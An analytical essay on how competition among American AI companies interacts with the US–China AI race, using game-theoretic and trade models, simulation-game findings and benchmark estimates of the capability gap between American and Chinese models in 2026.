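# Races between AI companies inside the race between the United States and China

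## How company competition and national rivalry fit together

A nested race is a competition among companies inside a country that is itself competing with another country. Artificial intelligence (AI) development is now a nested race. American companies compete to build the most capable models and sell them to the most customers, while the United States competes with China, whose own companies are in a similar contest. The domestic race is the competition among one country's AI developers, and the international race is the competition between the two countries for the more capable or more widely used AI. Analysts had noticed both levels by January 2025, when Struta (2025), writing for the market research firm S&P Global, described a rivalry between nations and competition among American companies for capital and Nvidia's chips.

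Both races centre on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The main American developers in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Kyle Chan testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind the American frontier (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*).

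### What the competitors are after

The companies compete for customers and for the resources they need to build models. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic and OpenAI are fighting over corporate clients, distribution through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and investors. A strong model brings in revenue and prestige. These attract capital, which pays for the staff and the compute (the computing power to train and run models) needed to build the next one. The two companies therefore had a practical reason to race to list on the stock market. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) explained that the first to list would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent.

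In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. A company with commitments that large cannot easily let its revenue stall for half a year.

The states' goals are less settled. American officials and companies have named at least three. The first is market share. David Sacks, the investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said it would count as winning if American technology made up about 80 percent of global compute in five years, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The second is military and strategic dominance. For that reason, a commission advising Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to reach artificial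 general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks. The third is political. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care and government services, not to reach AGI, though China's military and security agencies also want it for offence and defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise finds no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, quoting the view that the existing AGI race is mainly among companies based in the United States.

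That doubt matters, but the international race as defined here still exists. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind the American ones with far less compute. A Chinese model can overtake an American one whether or not anybody in the Chinese government has set that as a goal.

### One model, two races

A developer competes against all its rivals, domestic and foreign, with the same model. If Anthropic completes a training run that puts it three months further ahead, it gains three months on both OpenAI and Alibaba. A country has no lead apart from that of its companies, so the American lead is the time the leading Chinese company needs to reach the leading American company's current level.

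Suppose, for illustration, that American company A is two months ahead of American company B and ten months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and that all three improve at the same speed.

| | Domestic race | International race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | A leads B by 2 months | United States leads by 10 months |
| After A alone stops for 6 months | B leads A by 4 months | United States leads by 8 months |
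| After all American companies stop for 6 months | A leads B by 2 months | United States leads by 4 months |

A pause by A alone wrecks A's position and barely touches the country's, because B takes over as the American leader. A pause by every American company leaves the domestic order as it was and takes the full six months off the national lead. (Real followers do not move at a constant speed. Part of their progress comes from learning from the leader, so a leader that stops also gives them less to learn from, and the national loss could be smaller than in the table.)

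### How each race changes the other

Competition among American companies can build the country's lead over China. Sacks argued this in August 2025, in a post that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reproduced. He wrote that five major American companies were competing hard on frontier models, which brought out the best in each and helped the country win. Chan's spending figures are consistent with this. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion on AI across three years. The figures don't prove his argument, because American companies also have deeper capital markets and free access to the best chips, and would probably lead even with three strong competitors instead of five.

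The same competition can use up the time that a lead would otherwise provide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead partly so that it could later "cash in" some of its lead, using those months to make advanced AI safe. In the table, however, company A can use only two of the country's ten months before B passes it, and no single company can use the other eight. Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner assumed a government that would want to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the current administration.

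Domestic competition can also help foreign developers catch up. A company that wants customers has to let them query its models, and anyone who can query a model at scale can attempt distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Chan described distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributed to several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, and that OpenAI and Google had also documented. A company that wants developers to adopt its technology may also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Chan cautioned that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own, so access to American models explains only part of why they are close behind. Unusually, the foreign rivalry has also led American competitors to cooperate, and they have started sharing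 information with one another to stop distillation.

### Two claims that sound alike

People who oppose slowing AI down tend to treat two claims as one. The first is that a country cannot slow down alone, because its foreign rival would catch up. The second is that a company cannot slow down alone, because its competitors would take its customers, investors and staff.

Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) criticises the race narrative but accepts the claim about countries, that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. The best evidence for the claim about companies comes from Anthropic, which has called for a slower pace. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Yet on Mowshowitz's reading,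 the company tells investors that apart from admitting outside evaluators, it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to build better AI. Companies have reasons to state risks strongly in such a filing, so this is not a neutral forecast, but it does show what Anthropic was willing to promise its future owners.

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported in July 2026 that chief executives say they cannot slow down for fear that China will catch up. This treats competition between companies as if it were the rivalry between countries. For a single company it is mostly wrong, because an American company that pauses would lose ground mainly to other American companies.

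A national law answers only the claim about companies. It binds A and B at the same moment, so neither loses its place by complying (the bottom row of the table), but an American law does not bind Alibaba. Rendall and colleagues make the general point that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom on safety inside a state, but that this is much harder beyond its borders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps that follow the same division: action by a single company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries with government support, then coordination with authoritarian governments. How best to carry out the second step is still open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as a research question which light interventions could coordinate domestic projects and reduce racing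 among them.

The claim about countries does not make every national law futile, because it depends on how long a law delays developers compared with the country's lead. A duty to report accidents might delay a developer by a few days. A six-month halt would erase a four-month lead but not a ten-month one. Amodei hopes that pacing (deliberately improving frontier models more slowly than possible) could provide an extra year or two without giving up the American lead. If the lead is only several months, as Chan put it, most of that extra time would have to come from slowing Chinese developers as well, either by agreement or by keeping chips from them.

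### The China argument

The China argument is the claim that limiting American AI companies would let China overtake the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2018, before ChatGPT, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to Transformer, Sam Altman used a similar argument to seek public money in 2017, when he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars to match it; one of the officials later decided that the warning was a sales pitch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has more recently used the race with China to oppose limits on training AI with copyrighted material.

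By 2025, even people who wanted AI rules were debating them in terms of competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a consensus between Republicans and Democrats that any regulation must not hamper the country's ability to outcompete China, with Democrats adding that good guardrails can help innovation.

People can use the race with China to argue against limits on AI companies whatever the size of the American lead. Trump has said that the United States is leading and that he does not want to get in the way of that lead. The Heritage Foundation's 2026 commentary *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* described China as "no longer nine months behind" and nearly level, and also recommended light regulation. Each position is coherent by itself, but if a large lead and a vanished lead both count against limits, the people making the argument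 are not basing their conclusion on the size of the lead.

People who stand to gain from the argument may still be right, and Transformer accepts that some of them are sincere. A company's interests can also lead it to support limits. Dave Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the domestic race when Amodei called for a slowdown. The bottom row of the table shows why a leader might like a rule that keeps everyone in their current position.

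### Four questions, and what counts as evidence

Four questions make one nested race comparable with another:

1. Which race was closer, the one among the companies or the one between the countries?
2. Who invoked the foreign rival, and what did they stand to gain?
3. What limit did the government or the companies adopt or refuse?
4. What then happened to each race?

It is hard to show that the China argument blocked a limit on AI companies. Companies fight costly rules even in industries with no foreign rival, so a limit that fails after somebody mentions China may have failed for ordinary reasons. Three kinds of evidence would support the claim. First, the person with the power to decide gave the China argument as the reason at the time, and had been ready to adopt the limit before hearing it. Second, the changes fell on the parts of the limit that would slow American companies relative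 to Chinese ones. Third, other explanations, such as expense, legal doubts or pressure from donors, seem too weak to have produced the same result. If only the first condition holds, it is safer to say that the China argument accompanied the limit's failure.

An episode from May 2026 shows how quickly a seemingly clear case can become unclear. The White House had invited the heads of the large AI companies to watch Trump sign an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. It called off the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Trump said that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of the lead over China. The case seems clear at first because Trump had been about to sign and gave his reasons himself that day.

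But people familiar with the plans told Nextgov (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026) that several chief executives could not attend, and Fortune (2026) reported that technology figures had lobbied Trump not to sign. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) noted that Trump did not specify which changes he wanted. The White House released a version of the order twelve days later, on June 2. On this evidence, the China argument probably helped to delay the order. Whether it blocked anything depends on which provisions were cut during the delay and whether they would have slowed American developers.

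## What formal models predict when companies race inside racing countries

A company has more reason to cut corners on safety when a rival is close behind than when it has a long lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a simple game. The game has only one layer of competitors, but adding a second is easy and gives a rough answer to whether a national law can make a nested race safer.

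### How much safety a lead buys

In the game, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

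A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 0.05 equals one-twentieth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gains by undercutting when

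s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

If the leader's safety level starts above Δ/e (its lead divided by the enmity), the runner-up undercuts it, the leader cuts its own precautions in reply, and this repeats until the leader reaches Δ/e. The leader's safety level therefore settles at the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. With a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.5, it is 0.10, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. The runner-up could then win with a safety level of 0.05, but letting the leader win is also worth 0.05 to it (0.10 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut further.

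Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level s. With n teams and possible capabilities ranging up to µ, cutting safety by a tiny amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to the team. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut lowers its payoff by d. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at total safety if that number is above 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

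With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about capabilities | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only their own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Every team's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

More teams make this race more dangerous, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. More knowledge also makes it more dangerous, though full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a military technology and finds that public information is usually safer than private information, because states that learn about their rivals sometimes find that they are far apart and compete less. The exception is very decisive races, where a small lead in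 performance greatly raises the chance of victory.

AI companies are somewhere between these conditions. Rivals can test a model as soon as a company releases it, but they have to guess at what the company has not released.

### Adding a foreign rival

Armstrong and colleagues gave every pair of teams the same enmity, but mentioned letting it differ between pairs as a possible refinement. That refinement is enough to represent a nested race. The extension below uses invented numbers to illustrate this and is not a published result.

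Each rival makes the runner-up's calculation separately, so the leader has to choose a safety level that neither its closest domestic rival nor its closest foreign rival would gain by undercutting. That level is the smallest of three numbers: 1, the domestic lead divided by the domestic enmity, and the foreign lead divided by the foreign enmity.

In one example, the leading company is ahead of its domestic rival by 0.05, with an enmity of 0.5, and ahead of its foreign rival by 0.30, with an enmity of 0.9. The ratio of lead to enmity is 0.10 at home and 0.33 abroad, so without a law the leader's safety is 0.10. A law that requires the same safety level from every domestic company stops them from undercutting one another. It can raise safety to 0.33, but no further without the leader losing its lead. Above that level, the foreign developer gains by undercutting, and the law bars domestic companies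 from lowering their safety in response.

What happens beyond 0.33 is less obvious. Suppose the law demands 0.36. The foreign developer, which is 0.30 behind, wins with a safety level just under 0.06, so the first powerful AI is foreign and also less safe than it would have been with no law at all. But if the law demands total safety, the foreign developer can win with a level just under 0.70. For someone who cares only about avoiding a disaster, that is the best result in the example. A government with an enmity of 0.9 would value it at only 0.07 (0.70 × 0.1) and would much prefer its own company to win at 0.33. People who disagree about whether a country should restrain itself alone may therefore agree about the risks of AI and disagree about how bad it would be for the other country to win. (The example has a single foreign developer. One with a close rival of its own might have to take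 more risk.)

National rules can also achieve nothing, as other numbers show:

| Domestic lead ÷ enmity | Foreign lead ÷ enmity | Safety without a law | Highest safety a law can reach without losing the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.30 ÷ 0.9 = 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.09 ÷ 0.9 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.05 ÷ 0.9 = 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
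| 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.90 ÷ 0.9 = 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A national law helps only if the domestic ratio is smaller than the foreign one, which depends on enmity as well as on how far behind each rival is. In the second row, the foreign rival is almost twice as far behind as the domestic one but limits safety just as tightly because the enmity is higher. With these enmities, a national law can help only if the foreign rival is more than 1.8 times as far behind as the domestic one.

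Diplomacy can raise the ceiling for domestic law. If foreign enmity in the first row fell from 0.9 to 0.6, a law could reach 0.50 instead of 0.33. A longer foreign lead would have the same effect, unless the steps that lengthened it also made the two countries more hostile.

Analysts usually give real leads in months, and converting those into the terms of these formulas would require knowing how many months a company saves by dropping all its precautions. The game also has a single finish line and a single winner, while AI companies release models repeatedly and can change their precautions between releases. The ratios are therefore more useful for comparing situations than for predicting the chance of a disaster.

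### When a country earns more by restraining its own companies

Economists studied a related question in the 1980s, when governments were subsidising exporters. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1985) showed that a subsidy can make a country richer if few companies share the world market. In the simplest case, one domestic and one foreign company sell the same product in a third country, and each chooses how much to sell. Before they choose, the domestic government offers its company a subsidy. That company then sells more, the foreign company sells less, and the domestic company's profit rises by more than the subsidy costs.

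The foreign government can subsidise its firms too. Spencer and Brander (2008) noted in their encyclopedia entry *Strategic Trade Policy* that this can lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government's best choice is to subsidise, but both countries end up poorer than if neither had.

Dixit (1984), in *International Trade Policy for Oligopolistic Industries*, examined the effects of a subsidy when each country has several companies. According to *Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander, 1995), a survey of this research, the subsidy then also makes domestic companies take sales from one another. If there are many of them and few foreign ones, they "compete excessively from the national point of view", and the government should tax their exports instead.

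A short derivation shows when a subsidy stops being the better policy. Suppose n domestic and m foreign companies have the same cost per unit, and the price falls by 1 for every extra unit sold. The scale is set so that the price would be 100 above cost if nobody sold anything.

1. If the domestic companies together sell X, each foreign company earns most by selling (100 − X)/(m + 1). The price is then above cost by that same amount.
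2. The domestic companies' total profit is therefore X(100 − X)/(m + 1). It is largest when X = 50, however many foreign companies there are.
3. Without any policy, the domestic companies sell 100n/(n + m + 1) between them. This is more than 50 when n is greater than m + 1.

So the government gains by restraining its companies when n is greater than m + 1, and by pushing them to sell more when n is less than m + 1.

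In one example, four domestic companies compete with two foreign ones. Without government intervention, the four together sell about 57 units and earn a profit of 816. If their government limits them to 50 units, their profit rises to 833. Against five foreign companies, the same four sell only 40 units and earn 400. A subsidy that raises their sales to 50 units increases their profit to 417, after subtracting the cost of the subsidy.

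In the first case, restraint raises the profit of the home country's companies by only 2 percent, while the two foreign companies' profit rises from 408 to 556, or 36 percent. A finance ministry might accept that bargain, but a government that wants to stay ahead of the other country would probably refuse it. The model covers profit, not safety or security. It also assumes that companies sell every unit abroad, so it leaves out domestic customers, who benefit when competition lowers prices.

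The result also depends on how companies compete. Eaton and Grossman (1983), in *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy Under Oligopoly*, found that when companies compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the government should usually tax exports, even if the country has only one company. A company that cuts its price expects its rival to keep its price unchanged, but the rival cuts too. A tax makes the company less willing to cut its price. AI companies compete on price but are also short of computing capacity, so neither the price model nor the quantity model clearly fits them.

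The lesson for AI is that competition among a country's companies can be too strong for that country's own good, even when it has a foreign competitor. The exact formula is not a guide to AI policy, because the companies differ greatly in cost and size. It is a coincidence that the best-known developers, five American and four Chinese, fit n = m + 1, where the formula implies leaving the companies alone.

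### Contests inside contests

Karl Wärneryd's *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (1998) and Kai Konrad's *Bidding in Hierarchies* (2004) analyse contests in which groups first compete for a prize and the members of the winning group then compete over who gets it. Members who expect the second contest to take a lot of resources have less reason to help their group win the first.

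Suppose one country has two companies, the other has one, and the prize is worth 100. In every contest, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the two companies have agreed to split the prize, victory is worth 50 to each of them, and their country wins one time in three. If they will fight over it instead, each expects to spend 25 doing so, which leaves victory worth only 25 to each, and their country wins one time in five.

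This result would support ending the domestic race in order to win the international one, but it applies poorly to AI if the same effort serves both races. In the example, the effort a company puts into competing with its domestic rival does nothing against the foreign one. An AI company uses the same model against both, so domestic competition can add to the country's effort.

The model does fit spending that only moves resources between companies in the same country. If one American company hires a researcher away from another, the United States gains nothing unless the researcher is more productive in the new job. Several companies may also pay separately to discover the same technique. Merging domestic companies would avoid some of this waste but also remove their motive to outdo one another.

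### Why a closer race is not always more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' full-information game, the leader is less safe the closer its rival gets. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that this does not always hold between states. They modelled two states that can either use a risky technology immediately or wait until they have learned to make it safer.

If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A closer race is then more dangerous, as in the simpler model. But if hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will cut corners on safety and gamble on winning. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the trailing state no longer has to gamble to stay in the race.

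This complicates the two-layer example, in which a longer lead over the foreign rival could only help. A country far ahead of a hostile rival may be safe because the rival has no realistic chance of winning. If a domestic law uses up part of that lead, the rival may come close enough to take risks to win.

Stafford and colleagues also found that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, safety research that makes those technologies safer can lead them to go ahead, which can cancel some or all of the benefit. Similarly, a company that has refused to release a dangerous model might release it after a partial fix.

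### When regulation helps, and when it does harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a regulator should step in. They simulated a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. Safe developers work at speed 1, while unsafe developers work at a higher speed, s, but lose everything with probability p.

If every developer acts unsafely, the prize arrives s times as fast, but each developer loses its winnings with probability p. When the prize is large and close, developers as a group are therefore better off acting safely if s(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, if p is above 1 − 1/s.

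Individual developers choose safety only at a higher level of risk. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets s(1 − p) times the full prize against a safe one and s(1 − p) times half the prize against another unsafe one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, safety yields more on average only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

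For a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78:

- If the risk is below 0.33, unsafe development is better for the group as well as for each developer, and a rule against it lowers their average payoff.
- If the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, the group would be better off safe, but developers drift towards unsafe work. Regulation helps here.
- If the risk is above 0.78, developers choose safety anyway, and regulation changes nothing.

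The finding that regulation can do harm depends on whose payoffs count. Han and colleagues measured welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the race. If an accident also hurts people outside the race, regulation is worthwhile at risks below 0.33. When the prize is far away and developers depend on their earnings from each round, safe development usually prevails without intervention, and under some conditions encouraging developers to take more risks produces better results in the simulation.

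Their regulator also has authority over every developer, which no national regulator has in a nested race.

Domestic regulators may also fail to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators and users to this kind of simulation. In its basic version, regulators always do better by not enforcing the rules, because enforcement costs them money and their funding depends only on whether people use AI. Harsher punishments for developers don't solve this. Enforcement can become worthwhile if the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, or if users refuse to trust AI when the regulator has a bad reputation. A government that mainly wants its companies to beat foreign ones has less reason to offer such a reward.

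### What happened when people played the race

In the *Intelligence Rising* games, people play the roles that these models reduce to a few numbers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the basic design, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet or Microsoft and Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers two years. The teams secretly choose policies and research spending, then a facilitator decides what happens. Players can reach "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

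Most games had 8 to 12 players, though five games at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk, had 20 to 60. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, so the Chinese government's behaviour in the games mostly reflects how Westerners imagine it would act.

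A race between companies almost always developed when research was public. Companies recruited each other's staff and looked for projects that would speed up their research. They told governments that safety was important, but often gave it a low priority internally. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

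That result is striking because so many players knew about the risks, but it is weak evidence about real executives. The players had victory conditions to meet in a game that would soon end, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The designers also wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

In most games, the governments raced by proxy, backing companies with money, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, they competed directly, often after taking control of a company. The players usually split into national blocs. The Chinese government and its company behaved almost as one team, and often sat together to plan their moves without being told to. American companies wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation, and acted without their government's knowledge far more often than Chinese companies did.

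Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare, and when players reached one, somebody usually broke it. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. That bloc resembled the dangerous laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe, but it used cyberattacks or military force instead of deploying an unsafe system of its own.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit the better outcomes in some games to coordination between states and decisions to pause before reaching the most advanced systems. They also thought that China coordinated safe development at home more successfully because its government could take over its companies more easily. They based these judgements on memory and incomplete records, since facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The three people whose recollections they used had also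 designed the game, run it and helped to write the paper. Their reports of what "often" happened in the games therefore do not give probabilities for the real world.

When a game turned into a race between two American companies that neglected safety to beat each other, the Chinese team was more likely to respond with a physical attack, because its players feared an accident as well as an American victory. Domestic competition therefore made the foreign rival more dangerous, an effect that none of the formal models contains. The two-layer example describes the reverse effect, in which a foreign rival can make domestic companies less safe.

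## How close the companies and the countries are

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were a few weeks apart, while the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading American one. Google, Meta and SpaceX had a weaker year, and in August a Chinese developer scored slightly higher than all three on one widely used index. These figures compare released models, and other tests give quite different results, especially for China.

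### One Chinese model, several estimates

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the most capable American models.

The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that equals 50 percent when θ and δ are the same and rises towards 100 percent as θ grows. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models. DeepSeek's estimated capability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

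On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 1260 and DeepSeek scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

Other estimates put the same model much closer. DeepSeek wrote in its own technical paper that the model trailed by 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at only 2.2 months, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. CAISI found that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old.

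The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. PortBench's secrecy can't fully explain the wider gap, because the gap was just as wide (32 percent against 71) on hacking challenges that CAISI took from a university's training platform. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

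The eight-month lag is DeepSeek's, and China's may be shorter, because a country's position depends on its best company. DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer but not always the most advanced. The research organisation Epoch AI scored two other Chinese models released that April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, slightly above DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It estimated that V4 Pro was 8.6 months behind, which agrees with CAISI's estimate, but that Kimi K2.6 was only 5 months behind. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the Chinese models is uncertain.

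### From points to months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with a score of 157.33. The best American model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 162.48. There are at least three ways to turn that difference into months:

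1. Divide it by the usual rate of progress. The difference is 5.15 points, and 5.15 ÷ 14 is 0.37 of a year, or 4.4 months.
2. Find when the American trend line passed Kimi K3's score. That was around February 10, which is 5.1 months before Kimi K3 came out.
3. Find the first American model that scored at least as high. That was GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 4.4 months before.

These estimates agree well, but the score is uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. That range gives a lag of 3.1 to 7.3 months under the second method.

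The methods agree less well when the best models have just improved sharply. In April 2026, GLM-5.1 was 7.7 points behind the leader, or 6.6 months at the usual rate of progress, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached GLM-5.1's level only 4.6 months earlier. People quote both figures as "the gap", although 6.6 months is an estimate of how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and 4.6 months is a measure of how long ago a leader was at the follower's level.

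Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

### The two gaps side by side

Applying the first method to each developer's best model up to mid-August 2026 puts the domestic and international gaps on the same scale:

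| Developer | Best model | Epoch score | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

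OpenAI was about three weeks behind Anthropic, while the nearest Chinese company was more than four months behind. That put the Chinese company more than six times as far back as OpenAI, well past the 1.8 times at which a national law starts to help in the invented two-layer example. (The exact multiple means little, because the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than the margin of error.)

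This table fits poorly with Sacks's picture of five American companies competing hard at the frontier, since only two were clearly ahead of the best Chinese model. Google's rank was partly due to timing, because the models it had released since February were from its smaller Flash line. It moved up sharply in the autumn with Gemini 4.

Artificial Analysis publishes the most up-to-date comparison, its Intelligence Index. The version introduced in October gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's November model came first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62, 5 points more than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues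 to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on the same version in October.

An earlier ranking, from June, comes from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces Artificial Analysis's scores. The table shows how many points each company was behind Anthropic, which was first on all three dates:

| Date | OpenAI | Google | Best Chinese company listed |
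| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 (Alibaba) |
| October 27 | 1 | 8 | 12 (Moonshot) |
| November 18 | about 3 | 4 | 19 (Moonshot, October score) |

The June row uses an older version of the index, so the larger Chinese gap in October doesn't show that China fell further behind over the summer. The October and November rows use the same tests, and the gap grew between them because Anthropic released a better model.

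*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) expresses the latest gap in time, using a separate Artificial Analysis index built for comparing models across years. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 52 days when Moonshot first offered the model online on October 23, and 64 days when it released the weights on November 4. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model.

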